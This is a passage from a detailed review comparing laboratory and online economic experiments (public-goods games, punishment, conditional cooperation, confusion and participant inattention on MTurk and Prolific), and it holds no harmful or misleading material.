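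Part of the difference came from how the experimenters ran the online sessions. They paid online participants through PayPal and matched them with people who had already finished, while laboratory participants received cash and had partners in the same session. Hergueux describes extra laboratory sessions that introduced the online procedures one at a time. When laboratory participants also had partners from earlier sessions, their behavior in the trust game no longer differed significantly from that of online participants. The gap in the dictator game remained under both changes. Even with random assignment, then, an apparent effect of the internet may come from how the experimenters matched participants.

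People also made more mistakes at home. In a separate task about risk, 22 of the 202 online participants chose a certain €20 over a certain €38.50, compared with 5 of the 180 in the laboratory. Both groups came from the same pool and had the same instructions on their screens, though the experimenters also read them aloud in the laboratory.

The published abstract of *Social preferences in the online laboratory* describes a "strong overall parallelism" between the two settings. That description fits the public-goods game but overstates the similarity in the dictator game, in which online participants gave twice as much as those in the laboratory.

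### Other comparisons of the two settings

Other experimenters have found that people are less generous online. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*, randomly assigned students to play a workplace game in the laboratory or over the internet. A "principal" could require an "agent" to make a minimum effort or let the agent choose. Effort cost the agent little and benefited the principal a lot. When the principal imposed no minimum, agents made less effort online than in the laboratory. Imposing a minimum raised effort in both settings, but more so online.

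The experiment shows that the setting can change how people respond to a treatment, as well as how generous they are on average. However, it was not a public-goods game, and it tested a minimum requirement rather than punishment. If the setting affected responses to punishment in the same way, an online experiment would overstate the effect of punishment among people who meet in person. Ozono and Nakama had too few groups to rule this out.

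Ozono and Nakama count five earlier experiments that randomly assigned people from one sample to the laboratory or the internet. Two found no significant difference in generosity or cooperation, the Paris experiment found more generosity online, and two found less. One of these last two was by Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer. In the other, by Prissé and Jorrat, online participants were less willing to donate their earnings.

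The count also includes an experiment by Snowberg and Yariv that did not randomly assign people in the usual sense. According to *Comparing data gathered in an online and a laboratory experiment* (Hanaki, Hoshino and colleagues, 2022), the same students took part in both settings, a few months apart. That rules out differences between people, but the students may have learned something the first time. They behaved much the same in both settings, except that they took fewer risks in the laboratory and did better there on two tests of reasoning.

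These results don't necessarily contradict one another, because the experiments used different games. The clearest differences between the laboratory and the internet appeared in games where one person's choice directly affected another's earnings, such as the dictator game. Simple contributions to a public good have so far not differed significantly between the two settings.

Hanaki and colleagues also compared the laboratory with the internet, using Trustlab, a set of games and survey questions that the OECD developed to measure trust and cooperation. At Osaka University, 84 students took part in the laboratory and 116 online. Each student had 1,000 yen and played a public-goods game once, in a group of four with a multiplier of 1.6. The students also filled in contribution tables like the ones Fischbacher and colleagues used in Zurich.

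Hanaki and colleagues recruited both groups from the same pool of students, but let them sign up for the laboratory in November or the online session in December rather than assigning them at random, because they also wanted to know whether this self-selection would produce a difference. Their design therefore combines the effect of the setting with any difference between the students who chose each one. If more generous students preferred the laboratory and playing online made people more generous, the two effects could cancel out.

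Contributions did not differ significantly, although one of the two tests came close (p = 0.063). The contribution tables were also similar. Only the amounts that students sent in the trust game differed significantly (p = 0.040), and this difference was no longer significant after Hanaki and colleagues corrected for testing six measures. Such a correction reduces false positives but also makes real differences easier to miss, so it can't strengthen the case that the settings are alike. With 200 students, the experiment had a good chance, before the correction, of detecting differences of at least 0.4 standard deviations. This makes it more informative than the Kagoshima experiment but less informative than the Paris one.

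### Punishment that hardly worked

The Kagoshima experiment was the only one of these to include punishment, and Ozono and Nakama believe it was the first to test punishment with random assignment to the laboratory or the internet. It provides little evidence on whether punishment raises contributions online as it usually does in the laboratory, because the increase hardly appeared in either setting. Average contributions over ten rounds did not differ significantly with and without punishment, either in the laboratory (p = 0.979) or online (p = 0.276).

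Other parts of the laboratory pattern did appear. Without punishment, contributions declined significantly in both settings. They rose between the tenth and eleventh rounds, when punishment became available, although the rise in the laboratory fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). Restarting the game could have caused some or all of the rise. With punishment, contributions did not decline significantly, which Ozono and Nakama take as a sign that punishment sustained cooperation to some extent. But with 16 or 17 groups in each setting, a moderate decline could have gone undetected.

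Punishment was weaker in this game than in most earlier ones. If two members contribute everything and the third contributes nothing, the free rider earns 40 points instead of the 30 each member would earn under full cooperation. Canceling that gain of 10 takes five deduction points, which cost the other two members 2.5 points each. In the four-player game with the one-for-three price, three people share the cost of four deduction points and spend 1.33 each. Ozono and Nakama deliberately made punishment weak to keep contributions from rising so close to the maximum that they would hide any difference between the settings, but they may have made it too weak.

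### Online workers who contributed less than students

Ozono and Nakama then ran the same game with workers from Yahoo's crowdsourcing service, one of the largest in Japan. Of the 99 workers who started, 16 dropped out. The researchers excluded the groups those workers had been in, which left 63 people in 21 groups and removed more than a third of those who started.

The workers contributed less than the online students, by 0.70 standard deviations without punishment (p = 0.024) and 0.87 with it (p = 0.004). On MTurk, by contrast, workers had contributed more than laboratory participants. The workers' spending on punishment did not differ significantly from the students'.

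Ozono and Nakama conclude that the setting matters little and the sample matters a lot. Their claim about the sample has some support, but they can't say with any confidence which effect is larger. The 95 percent range for the difference between workers and students without punishment runs from about 0 to 1.4 standard deviations, which overlaps heavily with the range for the difference between the settings.

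The workers also played under different conditions from the students. A point was worth 0.2 yen to them and 1 yen to the students, and their fee for taking part was 30 yen instead of 500. They went straight to the game without joining a Zoom meeting, so they never heard from an experimenter. Ozono and Nakama statistically adjusted for age and sex and found similar results. But the students were about 20 and the workers averaged 46, and their ages barely overlapped, so the adjustment can do little to separate the effect of age from the effect of being a worker.

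The low pay may have affected how the workers played, although it is unclear how. Cooperating fully for all twenty rounds would have earned each worker only 40 yen more than not cooperating at all, compared with 200 yen for a student, so the workers had little reason to think hard about the game. But being generous also cost them little, which may be one reason the MTurk workers contributed so much. Ozono and Nakama found no earlier study in which lower pay reduced cooperation.

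Japanese students are also unlikely to be more cooperative than other Japanese adults. Hanaki and colleagues compared their Osaka students with about 2,500 people, chosen to represent the Japanese population by age, sex and income, who had played the same games online. This sample contributed more than the students. Ozono and Nakama cite another Japanese study, of fishermen in Toyama Bay, which also found students less cooperative. The low contributions on Yahoo's service may therefore reflect that particular group of workers or the conditions under which they played.

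### Did punishment lower contributions?

Surprisingly, the workers contributed less in rounds with punishment than in rounds without it (p = 0.002). The two parts always came in the same order, which could have produced this difference even if punishment had no effect.

The workers' contributions fell during the ten rounds without punishment. They did not rise significantly when punishment became available, and did not fall significantly afterwards. If contributions dropped steadily from 10 points to 5 over the first ten rounds and then stayed at 5, the average would be 7.5 without punishment and 5 with it, even though punishment had not reduced anyone's contributions. Punishment might even have helped by stopping a further decline.

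The order can't explain why punishment failed to raise contributions. Arechar and colleagues used the same order, as did Herrmann and colleagues in 16 cities, and contributions still rose sharply in Boston and on MTurk.

How people punish in Japan may be part of the explanation. Ozono and Nakama cite a conference paper by Funaki and others, who ran a game like the one from Zurich with Japanese students and also found that punishment had very little effect. Funaki suggests that antisocial punishment may be the reason, especially when the lowest contributor in a group punishes the highest. Antisocial punishment had also undermined cooperation among students in cities such as Athens and Muscat.

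Japanese students do contribute more when a strong penalty always falls on low contributors. In Mizuno and Shimizu's *Exploring Undermining Cooperation Effect of Punishment in Social Dilemma Contexts*, 200 students played over Zoom in groups of four. In one of the two conditions, anyone who contributed fewer than 10 points automatically lost 12. A student who contributed nothing instead of 10 saved 5 points but lost 12, and so was left 7 points worse off. In the five rounds with this penalty, contributions were 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations higher than in the condition without it. Most of the difference disappeared in the next five rounds, after the experimenters removed the penalty.

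The two conditions ran at the same time, so the order of play can't explain the result. But an automatic penalty never falls on a cooperator, and nobody can take revenge for it. The weak effect in Kagoshima could therefore have come from punishment that was too mild, or from students who punished the wrong people. Ozono and Nakama published their data, which should show how often students punished high contributors.

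## Conditional cooperation in online samples

In the MTurk experiment by Arechar and colleagues, workers contributed more when their partners had just done so, but the regression could not show how many workers were conditional cooperators. Other researchers have tested for conditional cooperation online more directly. Some put computer players into live games and observed how the human players reacted, while others used the strategy method, in which each person fills in a contribution table. Researchers found conditional cooperation with both methods, and the share of conditional cooperators in the strategy-method studies was about the same as in laboratories. Critics object that many of these conditional cooperators, in laboratories as well as online, have misunderstood the game.

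### Computer players in a network

Suri and Watts first checked whether their MTurk workers contributed like Fehr and Gächter's students in Zurich. In 24 of their 113 experiments, the workers played in ordinary groups of four with an MPCR of 0.4, as the students had. The workers received 10 points per round instead of 20, but the share they contributed closely matched the students'.

This is hard to reconcile with the later MTurk experiment, in which workers contributed 50 percent more than laboratory participants. The laboratory averages were similar (7.5 points out of 20 in Zurich's fixed groups and 8.3 at Harvard and Yale), so the discrepancy probably comes from differences between the two sets of workers. Suri and Watts recruited theirs from a panel of people who had played before, which may be part of the reason. They also made the comparison on a graph, without a formal test.

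Another 16 experiments compared two rates of pay, which made little difference. In each of the remaining 73 experiments, 24 players formed a network in which each had five neighbors. For each point a player contributed, that player and each neighbor received 0.4 points, so the player lost 0.6 points and the neighbors gained 2 in total.

Players saw only their own five neighbors, so the game looked the same from every position. The networks differed in how often a player's neighbors were also neighbors of one another. In the most clustered network, which consisted of four separate groups of six, every pair of a player's neighbors was linked. In the least clustered one, which had random links, 9 percent of these pairs were. The figures for the other three networks were 80, 60 and 41 percent.

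Many theorists had expected clustering to help cooperation. If two conditional cooperators share a generous neighbor and also see each other's contributions, each has two reasons to contribute more, so a cluster of cooperators should keep contributing for longer despite free riders.

Suri and Watts ran 23 games in which every player was human. Contributions declined in much the same way in all five networks, with no significant difference in any round (the smallest p-value was 0.17). But each network had only three to eight games, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. An earlier experiment by Cassar had reported differences between networks. Suri and Watts point out that most of the gap in Cassar's experiment was already there in the first 20 of 80 rounds, so it may have come from chance differences in how generously players started.

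The next 30 games are more informative. They included four computer players that always gave everything or always gave nothing. In every network except the random one, each human player had exactly one computer player as a neighbor. People contributed more when next to computer players that gave everything and less when next to those that gave nothing.

This is better evidence of conditional cooperation than a regression on partners' past contributions, because the computer's contributions never depended on what anyone else did. It does not rule out self-interest, however. People kept the same neighbors for ten rounds, so a selfish player might match a generous neighbor to encourage further contributions.

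The results with computer players also show why clustering did not raise contributions. Neighbors gave more similar amounts than non-neighbors, and more similar still if they shared a computer neighbor, but they could converge on a low amount as easily as on a high one. A tight cluster of conditional cooperators sustains high contributions, but it also makes them fall faster once someone starts giving less.

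In the last 20 games, Suri and Watts placed the four generous computers in two adjacent pairs to see whether generosity would spread to people not directly linked to a computer. Fowler and Christakis had claimed that cooperation spreads up to three steps from person to person. Suri and Watts found no such effect. People two steps from a computer gave slightly less than people in the same positions in the all-human games.

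Contagion may have been too small to detect. If all five of a player's neighbors give 5 points and a computer that gives 10 replaces one of them, the neighbors' average rises by 1 point. Under the rule that Fischbacher and Gächter fitted to their contribution tables, the player then gives about 0.4 points more. Someone two steps from the computer, with two such players as neighbors, sees an average that is 0.17 points higher and gives 0.07 points more. If people matched their neighbors one for one, these increases in giving would be 1 point and 0.4 points, which would be easier to detect. The failure to detect contagion therefore fits the partial matching in the Zurich tables better than one-for-one matching.

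Neither fits the finding that people with two generous computer players as neighbors gave more than people with none but less than people with one. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity tempts people to free ride. The games compared were played weeks apart, but a rerun of the all-human games showed no general drop in contributions over that time.

### How a table becomes a type

Researchers classify each participant by the 21 entries in their contribution table. Free riders are easy to identify because all their entries are zero. Researchers usually identify conditional cooperators with a rank correlation, which measures how consistently the entries rise with the average contribution of the other group members, but not how much they rise.

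A participant who writes 0 in the first ten rows and 1 in the other eleven has a rank correlation of 0.87, which is significant even at the 0.001 level. This participant never offers more than 1 point out of 20 but is classified as a conditional cooperator, just like someone who matches the others exactly.

Studies also use different significance levels. Fischbacher and Gächter reported 55 percent conditional cooperators among their 140 participants. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) applied the 0.001 level to the same tables and got 52 percent.

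They also tried a rule that takes size into account by matching each table to the closest of five model tables. These include one full of zeros, one with contributions equal to the others' and one with half that amount. Under this rule, 43 percent of the 44 students in the first Zurich experiment mainly maximized their own earnings, compared with 30 percent who counted as free riders under the original rule.

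Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, collected 17 replications of the Zurich experiment, with more than 7,000 observations. They found that researchers had not always used the same criteria to classify participants, so they refined the definitions and reclassified everyone. Conditional cooperation remained the most common pattern. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), a later laboratory study, gives its average share as 62 percent.

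### The shares online

Cherry, McEvoy and Sælen, in *Conditional Cooperation and Cultural Worldviews*, had 201 American MTurk workers fill in the tables, with groups of four and an MPCR of 0.4. They classified 73.6 percent as conditional cooperators and 16.9 percent as free riders.

The workers also completed a short questionnaire on their political outlook. Of those who scored above the median for individualism, 63 percent were conditional cooperators and 26 percent free riders. Among the rest, 84 percent were conditional cooperators and 8 percent free riders. Two samples recruited in the same way could therefore differ noticeably just because one had more individualists. Views about hierarchy and equality made no significant difference.

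Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2022), in *Social value orientation and conditional cooperation in the online one-shot public goods game*, recruited 250 people on Prolific for one study and 504 for another, mostly from Britain and the United States. Participants made a single contribution, guessed what the others had given and then filled in the table. Contributions were doubled and split equally among four players, so the MPCR was 0.5.

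A third study, *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation* (Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia, 2026), used a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma. It gave the game to 259 students in Verona twice, first as a hypothetical question in an online survey and then, at least a week later, for money in a laboratory. Each student said what they would do if the other player cooperated and if the other player defected. A conditional cooperator cooperates only if the other player does.

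The table compares these results with several from laboratories. The figures for the Prolific samples use Thöni and Volk's definitions and combine the two conditions of the larger study.

| Sample | People | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Test for conditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, review by Thöni and Volk | 7,000+ observations | 62% (average) | – | Refined definitions |
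| Laboratory, Zurich (Fischbacher and Gächter) | 140 | 52% | 23% | Rank correlation, p < 0.001 |
| Laboratory, Norwich (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy) | 148 | 53% | 22% | Rank correlation, p < 0.001 |
| Laboratory, Lausanne (*The Strategy Method*) | 845 | 76% | 10% | Refined definitions |
| MTurk (Cherry and colleagues) | 201 | 74% | 17% | Rank correlation, p < 0.01 |
| Prolific, smaller study (Bilancini and colleagues) | 250 | 63% | 2% | Refined definitions |
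| Prolific, larger study (Bilancini and colleagues) | 504 | 61% | 4% | Refined definitions |
| Online survey, Verona, no money (Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia) | 259 | 83% | 8% | Two choices in a prisoner's dilemma |
| Laboratory, Verona, for money (same students) | 259 | 78% | 19% | Two choices in a prisoner's dilemma |

The share of conditional cooperators in online public-goods games was 61 to 74 percent, within the range of the laboratory samples. The Prolific figures are especially close to the average in the review and are based on the same definitions. The Verona figures come from a different game with only four possible response patterns, so they are not directly comparable with the rest.

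Only 26 of the 754 people on Prolific were free riders, who wrote 21 zeros. This was a far smaller share than in any of the laboratory samples. Prolific also had many unconditional cooperators, who offer a positive amount regardless of what the others do. They made up 14 percent of participants in the smaller study and 17 percent in the larger one. *Conditional cooperation* (2018), the working-paper version of the review, describes this pattern as "very rare."

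Money may explain some of this. By giving nothing instead of everything, a Prolific participant gained 10 points, worth 10 pence, while an MTurk worker in the study by Cherry and colleagues gained 12 points, worth $1.20. The MTurk workers offered 7.0 points out of 20 on average when they knew nothing about the others, and the participants in the smaller Prolific study offered 14.8. These two online samples differ more from each other than the MTurk workers do from most laboratory students.

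The setting alone is a less likely explanation, because the contribution tables that Hanaki and colleagues collected from Osaka students were similar in the laboratory and online.

### What a type predicts

If the label "conditional cooperator" describes a lasting trait, it should help predict how a person behaves. Bilancini and colleagues tested this using participants' guesses about how much the others would give. People who expected more from the others gave more themselves, but this was just as true of people whose tables had not classified them as conditional cooperators.

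The tables predicted contributions better than the labels did. The researchers looked up the row that matched each participant's guess about what the others would give. A participant who expected the others to give 12, for instance, was predicted to give the amount they had written in row 12. These predictions were significantly related to actual contributions, so the answers in the tables were not arbitrary.

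The label may fail because it leaves out most of the information in the table. Bilancini and colleagues also point out that free riders were the only type who responded much less to their beliefs in earlier laboratory work, and that their own sample had hardly any free riders. The causation between guesses and contributions might also be reversed, since generous people tend to assume that others are generous too.

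Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia ran a stricter test by classifying the same 259 students in both an online survey and the laboratory. The two classifications matched for 187 students (72 percent), but about 66 percent would have matched by chance because most students were conditional cooperators both times.

Students' answers in the survey somewhat predicted their behavior in the laboratory. Of the 214 students who were conditional cooperators online, 82 percent were also conditional cooperators in the laboratory, compared with 58 percent of the other 45. The survey estimated the number of conditional cooperators fairly well but was poor at identifying which students they were.

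The survey also asked about personality, trust, altruism, reciprocity and what people thought was appropriate behavior in the game, but these measures did little to predict conditional cooperation. Apart from the hypothetical game, only patience predicted it in all of the main regressions. Patient students were less likely to be conditional cooperators, which the researchers had not expected. Together, the measures explained only about 2 percent of the variation, after adjustment for their number. When the researchers used an algorithm to select individual questions, one about the value of a thank-you gift also helped predict conditional cooperation.

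The number of free riders rose from 20 in the survey to 48 in the laboratory. Exploiting a cooperator paid 40 percent more than cooperating in the survey's hypothetical game (€35 instead of €25) but only 27 percent more in the laboratory's real one (€19 instead of €15), so the incentive to free ride was, if anything, weaker in the laboratory. Real money is the most likely reason for the increase, although the setting also changed. Unpaid online surveys probably undercount free riders.

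### Cooperating with computers

A contribution table can slope upward for reasons unrelated to fairness. Someone who is trying to make money may misread the rules and believe that the most profitable contribution depends on what the others give. That person will also write higher numbers in the rows where others give more.

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West replaced the other players with computers and report that people divided into the same types as when they play with humans. Nobody benefits from a contribution to a computer, so a person who understands the game and wants either money or fairness should contribute zero in all 21 decisions.

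The Lausanne experiment repeated the test with 845 participants, most of them under 26. Each filled in one table for human partners and one for computers, which would contribute random amounts. Before the computer game, participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that their group included only them and the computer.

Replacing human partners with computers made little difference. With human partners, 76 percent of participants were conditional cooperators, and with computers 69 percent still were. The average contribution they entered fell only from 6.8 points to 6.0. Taken at face value, about nine tenths of what people gave did not depend on having a human recipient. Only 7 percent of participants cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, as a conditional cooperator who understood the game should.

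The 7 percent figure comes from a strict test, because someone who offered people 10 points and computers 2 would fail it as long as the entries for computers also rose. Only 24 percent of those who cooperated with humans filled in both tables identically, but most of the changes must have been small, or the averages would be further apart.

The effect size is roughly consistent with the result of Katuščák and Miklánek, who attributed two thirds of conditional cooperation to confusion, anchoring and other residual causes.

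The objection also calls into question the usual explanation for why contributions decline, which is that conditional cooperators cut back. Burton-Chellew and West (*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*) used data from 237 published games to test this explanation against the idea that players start out confused and gradually learn which choices earn them more. They favor the learning explanation, as do Burton-Chellew and Guérin (*Self-interested learning is more important*, 2022), who separated information about partners' decisions from information about players' own earnings.

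Other researchers disagree. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with one in which players had little information, and found that simple learning could not produce the usual decline in contributions. Learning also does not easily explain Andreoni's finding that contributions recover after a restart.

### Replies to the objection

Some psychologists doubt that people who cooperate with a computer are making the kind of mistake critics describe. In *Kindly Confused*, Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) found that "social" variables predicted how much people cooperated with computers. If kindness is a habit, people might extend it even to a partner that cannot benefit from it.

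The Lausanne researchers have a good answer to this. If habit can lead players to contribute when they are playing with a computer, it can also lead them to contribute when they are playing with anonymous strangers they will never meet again. The experiment would then measure players' habits, and would be weak evidence of whether they wanted these strangers to have the money.

The best evidence that some conditional cooperators understand the game's incentives comes from Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy. They had 148 people in Norwich fill in tables for the standard game and for three others in which giving nothing was not the most profitable choice. In one of those three, a player earned most by contributing exactly 7 points, whatever the others did.

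If the others in this game give an average of 2 points, a player who blindly copies them also gives 2. Compared with giving 7, that costs the player 75 pence and each of the three partners £2. Matching makes sense only when the others give more than 7, because the player then gives up some money to benefit the group.

Most people who had closely matched others' contributions in the standard game chose the contribution that earned them the most when others gave little, and matched the others when they gave more. A confused person or one following a fixed rule would have had no reason to switch at the right point.

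But these strong conditional cooperators were only 27 percent of the sample. Another 22 percent were weak conditional cooperators, who match about half of what others contribute, and their behavior in the other games was much more scattered. The screen also showed what each point would earn in each account, which probably made the game easier to understand than usual. The experiment shows that about a quarter of people are conditional cooperators who understand the game well, well below the 62 percent in the review.

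Another way to test the objection is to remove the confusion and see whether cooperation disappears. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategy would earn the most for themselves and which would earn the most for the group. The information had no significant effect on their contribution tables or on what they gave in a repeated game.

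Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants extra training before they played. Participants then contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed. By the researchers' own measure, at most 4 percent still misunderstood the game after training.

In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) object that this figure depends on the question asked. Wang, Li and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most when the others had contributed 30 units in total. They also asked whether the most profitable contribution in a single round depends on what the others give, a question taken from the 2016 computer experiment. It doesn't, but 74 percent of the people in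 their second study got this wrong after passing a quiz.

A participant might know that the best reply to 30 is zero and still believe that contributing can influence the others in the same round. The abstract question may also be harder to read, since participants could take "should" as a question about fairness. Either way, 4 percent is too low an estimate of the rate of misunderstanding. Strømland and colleagues cite an earlier study of 2,042 people by Fosgaard and others, in which about 40 percent failed a question much like the easier one.

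Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) also challenged the result in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*. Wang, Li and colleagues responded in *Reply to Strømland et al.* that researchers should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. This advice is sensible for future experiments, but it doesn't help with existing ones, in which researchers did not minimize confusion.

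The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. People in Lausanne also gave significantly more to humans than to computers, so confusion doesn't explain all of the giving. Wang, Li and colleagues' main finding, a significant difference between the human and computer conditions, is compatible with a great deal of confusion in both.

Contribution tables can still be useful when the people who filled them in were confused. Wolff (2025) used measured contribution tables to predict how groups would behave in one-shot games, and the predictions were fairly accurate. People who misread the rules consistently are still predictable, but we can't infer what they value from their tables.

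### Is confusion worse online?

Online experiments usually have only comprehension questions to guard against confusion, whereas laboratory participants can also ask the experimenter for help. How an online study treats people who fail those questions therefore matters a lot.

Arechar and colleagues required participants to answer comprehension questions correctly before playing, and their MTurk workers needed no more attempts than the laboratory participants. Suri and Watts turned away anyone who got the same question wrong twice. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, another MTurk study, did not let people take part if they got any of four questions wrong.

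Bilancini and colleagues kept all participants, although only 25 percent in the smaller study and 26 percent in the larger one had answered every control question correctly. Many other experiments would have made the rest try again or leave. The objection that participants were confused is therefore particularly serious for these two samples, which match the laboratory average best. Confusion might also be one reason there were so few free riders, since few people who misunderstand the game will enter 21 zeros.

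Asking participants whether they understood the task can't replace testing their understanding, because people who believe that the best contribution depends on what others contribute don't know that they are confused. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 percent of participants reported that they had not fully understood the task.

The effect of confusion on the Prolific results is unclear. In the larger study, people who had answered every question correctly did not contribute significantly less overall. But they contributed about 13 percent of their points less than others who had the same expectations and were equally generous in a separate task, according to a model that accounts for the upper and lower limits on contributions. This difference was not significant in the smaller study.

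Careless answering doesn't fully explain the contributions either. Bilancini and colleagues put half of the larger sample under time pressure and paid the other half to write down a reason before deciding. Those who wrote a reason contributed 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.5 under time pressure. If people contributed mainly because they hadn't stopped to think, those who wrote a reason should have contributed less. But having to justify a decision may make people want to look generous, and thinking longer won't correct a misreading of the rules.

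If the critics are right that players learn what pays, contributions should fall with experience. Suri and Watts have unusually good data on this because some of their MTurk panel played up to 40 ten-round games, far more practice than any laboratory participant in these experiments had. On average, these veterans contributed as much as newcomers. People who kept coming back had not been more cooperative than the rest, so selective return is unlikely to explain this result. Some veterans may still have understood the game perfectly and contributed early on to encourage their neighbors.

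Online participants also pay some attention to who receives the money. *Social preferences toward humans and machines* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,198 people on Prolific. Participants who knew nothing about what a machine would earn showed only weak social preferences toward it. The researchers conclude that cooperation with machines depends on what people know about the machine's earnings. This dependence would be unexpected if people had misunderstood the task.

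An MTurk worker who suspects that the other players don't exist may fill in the table for human partners as if they were computers. A small difference between the two tables could therefore come from disbelief as well as confusion. This is less of a problem in the Lausanne laboratory, which forbids deception.

The objection applies more strongly to online studies that let everyone through than to those with a compulsory quiz. There is little evidence that it applies much more strongly to online studies with a quiz than to laboratory experiments, where many people cooperate with computers even with an experimenter in the room. Neither Cherry and colleagues nor Bilancini and colleagues had participants fill in a table for computer partners. Adding one would cost little, and if people from the same pool were randomly assigned to the laboratory or the internet, comparing the two groups' tables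 would show directly whether online answers contain more confusion.

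## Whether online participants respond to incentives as laboratory students do

Some participants try to work out the rules of a public-goods game and misunderstand them, while others may click through without reading anything. Average contributions won't reveal this inattention, because someone who picks a number from 0 to 20 at random gives 10 points on average, well within the range that attentive players give. An online sample full of random answers could therefore match a laboratory average.

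A better test is to change the payoffs and see whether behavior changes. Suppose researchers raise the MPCR and attentive players respond by contributing 12 points instead of 6. If 40 percent of the sample clicks at random, contributing 10 points on average, the overall average rises only from 7.6 points to 11.2. The measured effect shrinks from 6 points to 3.6, so the researchers need about 2.8 times as many people to detect it as reliably.

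A weak response online could come from random clicking, but participants who read everything carefully might also react less to the payoffs than students do. Screening out careless participants won't make the attentive ones respond more.

### Four games for five populations

Rigotti, Wilson and Gupta tried to separate these explanations in *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (2023). They spent about $1,650 on each of five populations, which paid for 74 University of Pittsburgh students in a laboratory, 74 at home over Zoom, 548 ordinary MTurk workers, 541 MTurk workers approved by the screening company CloudResearch, and 385 people on Prolific. All had passed a comprehension check.

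Each person played four games with an anonymous partner, choosing between two options labeled A and B. The table shows the player's own earnings, with these options renamed "cooperate" and "defect".

| | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the player defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma, strong temptation | $21 | $2 | $28 | $8 |
| Dilemma, weak temptation | $19 | $8 | $22 | $9 |
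| No dilemma, game A | $17 | $12 | $16 | $10 |
| No dilemma, game B | $15 | $16 | $10 | $11 |

In both dilemmas, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does. The gain is $6 or $7 when the temptation is strong and $1 or $3 when it is weak. Based on earlier laboratory research by Charness and others, Rigotti and colleagues expected 48 percent of people to cooperate under the strong temptation and 65 percent under the weak one.

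In games A and B, cooperating earns more for the player and for the pair, so Rigotti and colleagues count defection in either game as a sign of inattention. But a player might defect in game A out of spite, much as some players punish cooperators, because defecting there costs the player $1 or $2 and the partner $5 or $6. Game B is a better test of inattention, because defecting costs the player $5 and gives the partner $1.

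### Careless or unmoved?

On MTurk, 37 percent of ordinary workers defected in at least one of games A and B, compared with 11 to 16 percent of participants in the other populations. The share of careless workers must be higher than 37 percent, because a quarter of those who click at random will cooperate in both games. Some workers also seem to have chosen whichever option came first. When the screen listed defection first, the share who defected at least once rose by 16 percentage points.

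Rigotti and colleagues corrected for both problems to estimate how many people were inattentive. The table compares these estimates with how much more often people cooperated when the temptation was weak. The last column gives the difference expected if attentive people everywhere responded as strongly as attentive laboratory students.

| | Inattentive | Rise in cooperation, in percentage points | Rise expected from inattention alone |
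|---|---|---|---|
| Students, laboratory | 14% | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Students, Zoom | 22% | 12.2 | 11.2 |
| MTurk, ordinary workers | 55% | Below zero | 6.3 |
| MTurk, approved workers | 16% | 7.4 | 12.0 |
| Prolific | 18% | 1 | 11.8 |

People on Prolific were almost as attentive as the laboratory students but hardly reacted to the change in temptation, so inattention can explain only a small part of their weak response. Among ordinary MTurk workers, inattention would have roughly halved the effect of temptation, but the effect disappeared.

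The student results depend on very few people, since a rise of 12.2 percentage points in a sample of 74 is nine students. Going by the figures in the appendix, 16 laboratory students cooperated only when the temptation was weak, and 7 did the reverse. The 95 percent range for the true rise is roughly 0 to 25 points, compared with −4 to 6 on Prolific. Students probably responded more than Prolific participants, especially since the laboratory and Zoom samples gave the same result, but it is hard to know how much more.

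The stakes were also lower online. Every student received the earnings from one of the four games, while only one in ten online pairs did. The $7 temptation was therefore worth $1.75 on average to a student and less than 18 cents to someone online. Low stakes may have weakened the online response, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the approved MTurk workers played for the same stakes as people on Prolific and responded significantly.

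Rigotti and colleagues then recruited more people from Prolific and the approved list and added two dilemmas with much stronger temptations. Cooperation fell by 26 percentage points in both populations between the weakest temptation and the strongest, from 58 percent to 32 percent on Prolific. So people on Prolific do respond to incentives if the change is large enough.

Rigotti and colleagues point out that this is only about half of the 48-point drop they would expect in a laboratory. But no students played the new games, so the 48 points are a prediction from a formula fitted to the earlier laboratory research. The same formula had predicted a 17-point difference between the original dilemmas, while the actual difference among students was 12 points.

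### Noise against price

Careless participants are less of a problem if participants are cheap to recruit. A laboratory student cost $22.08, a Prolific participant $4.36, an approved MTurk worker $3.23 and an ordinary MTurk worker $3.01. The same budget would pay for about 75 laboratory students or 548 ordinary MTurk workers.

The chance of detecting an effect depends roughly on the size of the effect multiplied by the square root of the number of people. If inattention were the only difference between populations, the effect would be proportional to the share of attentive people. The product would then be 0.86 × √75, or 7.4, for the laboratory, 0.45 × √548, or 10.5, for ordinary MTurk workers, 16 for Prolific and 19 for the approved list. Ordinary MTurk workers would therefore be better value for money than the laboratory, even though most of them aren't paying attention.

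The ranking changes when Rigotti and colleagues use the responses they observed. The approved list still comes first, but the students now come second, because even a large sample helps little when people barely respond to incentives.

Screening made a big difference within MTurk. Of the 548 ordinary workers, CloudResearch identified 162 as on its approved list, and Rigotti and colleagues estimate that only 19 percent of those 162 were inattentive. The overall figure of 55 percent implies that about 70 percent of the other workers were inattentive.

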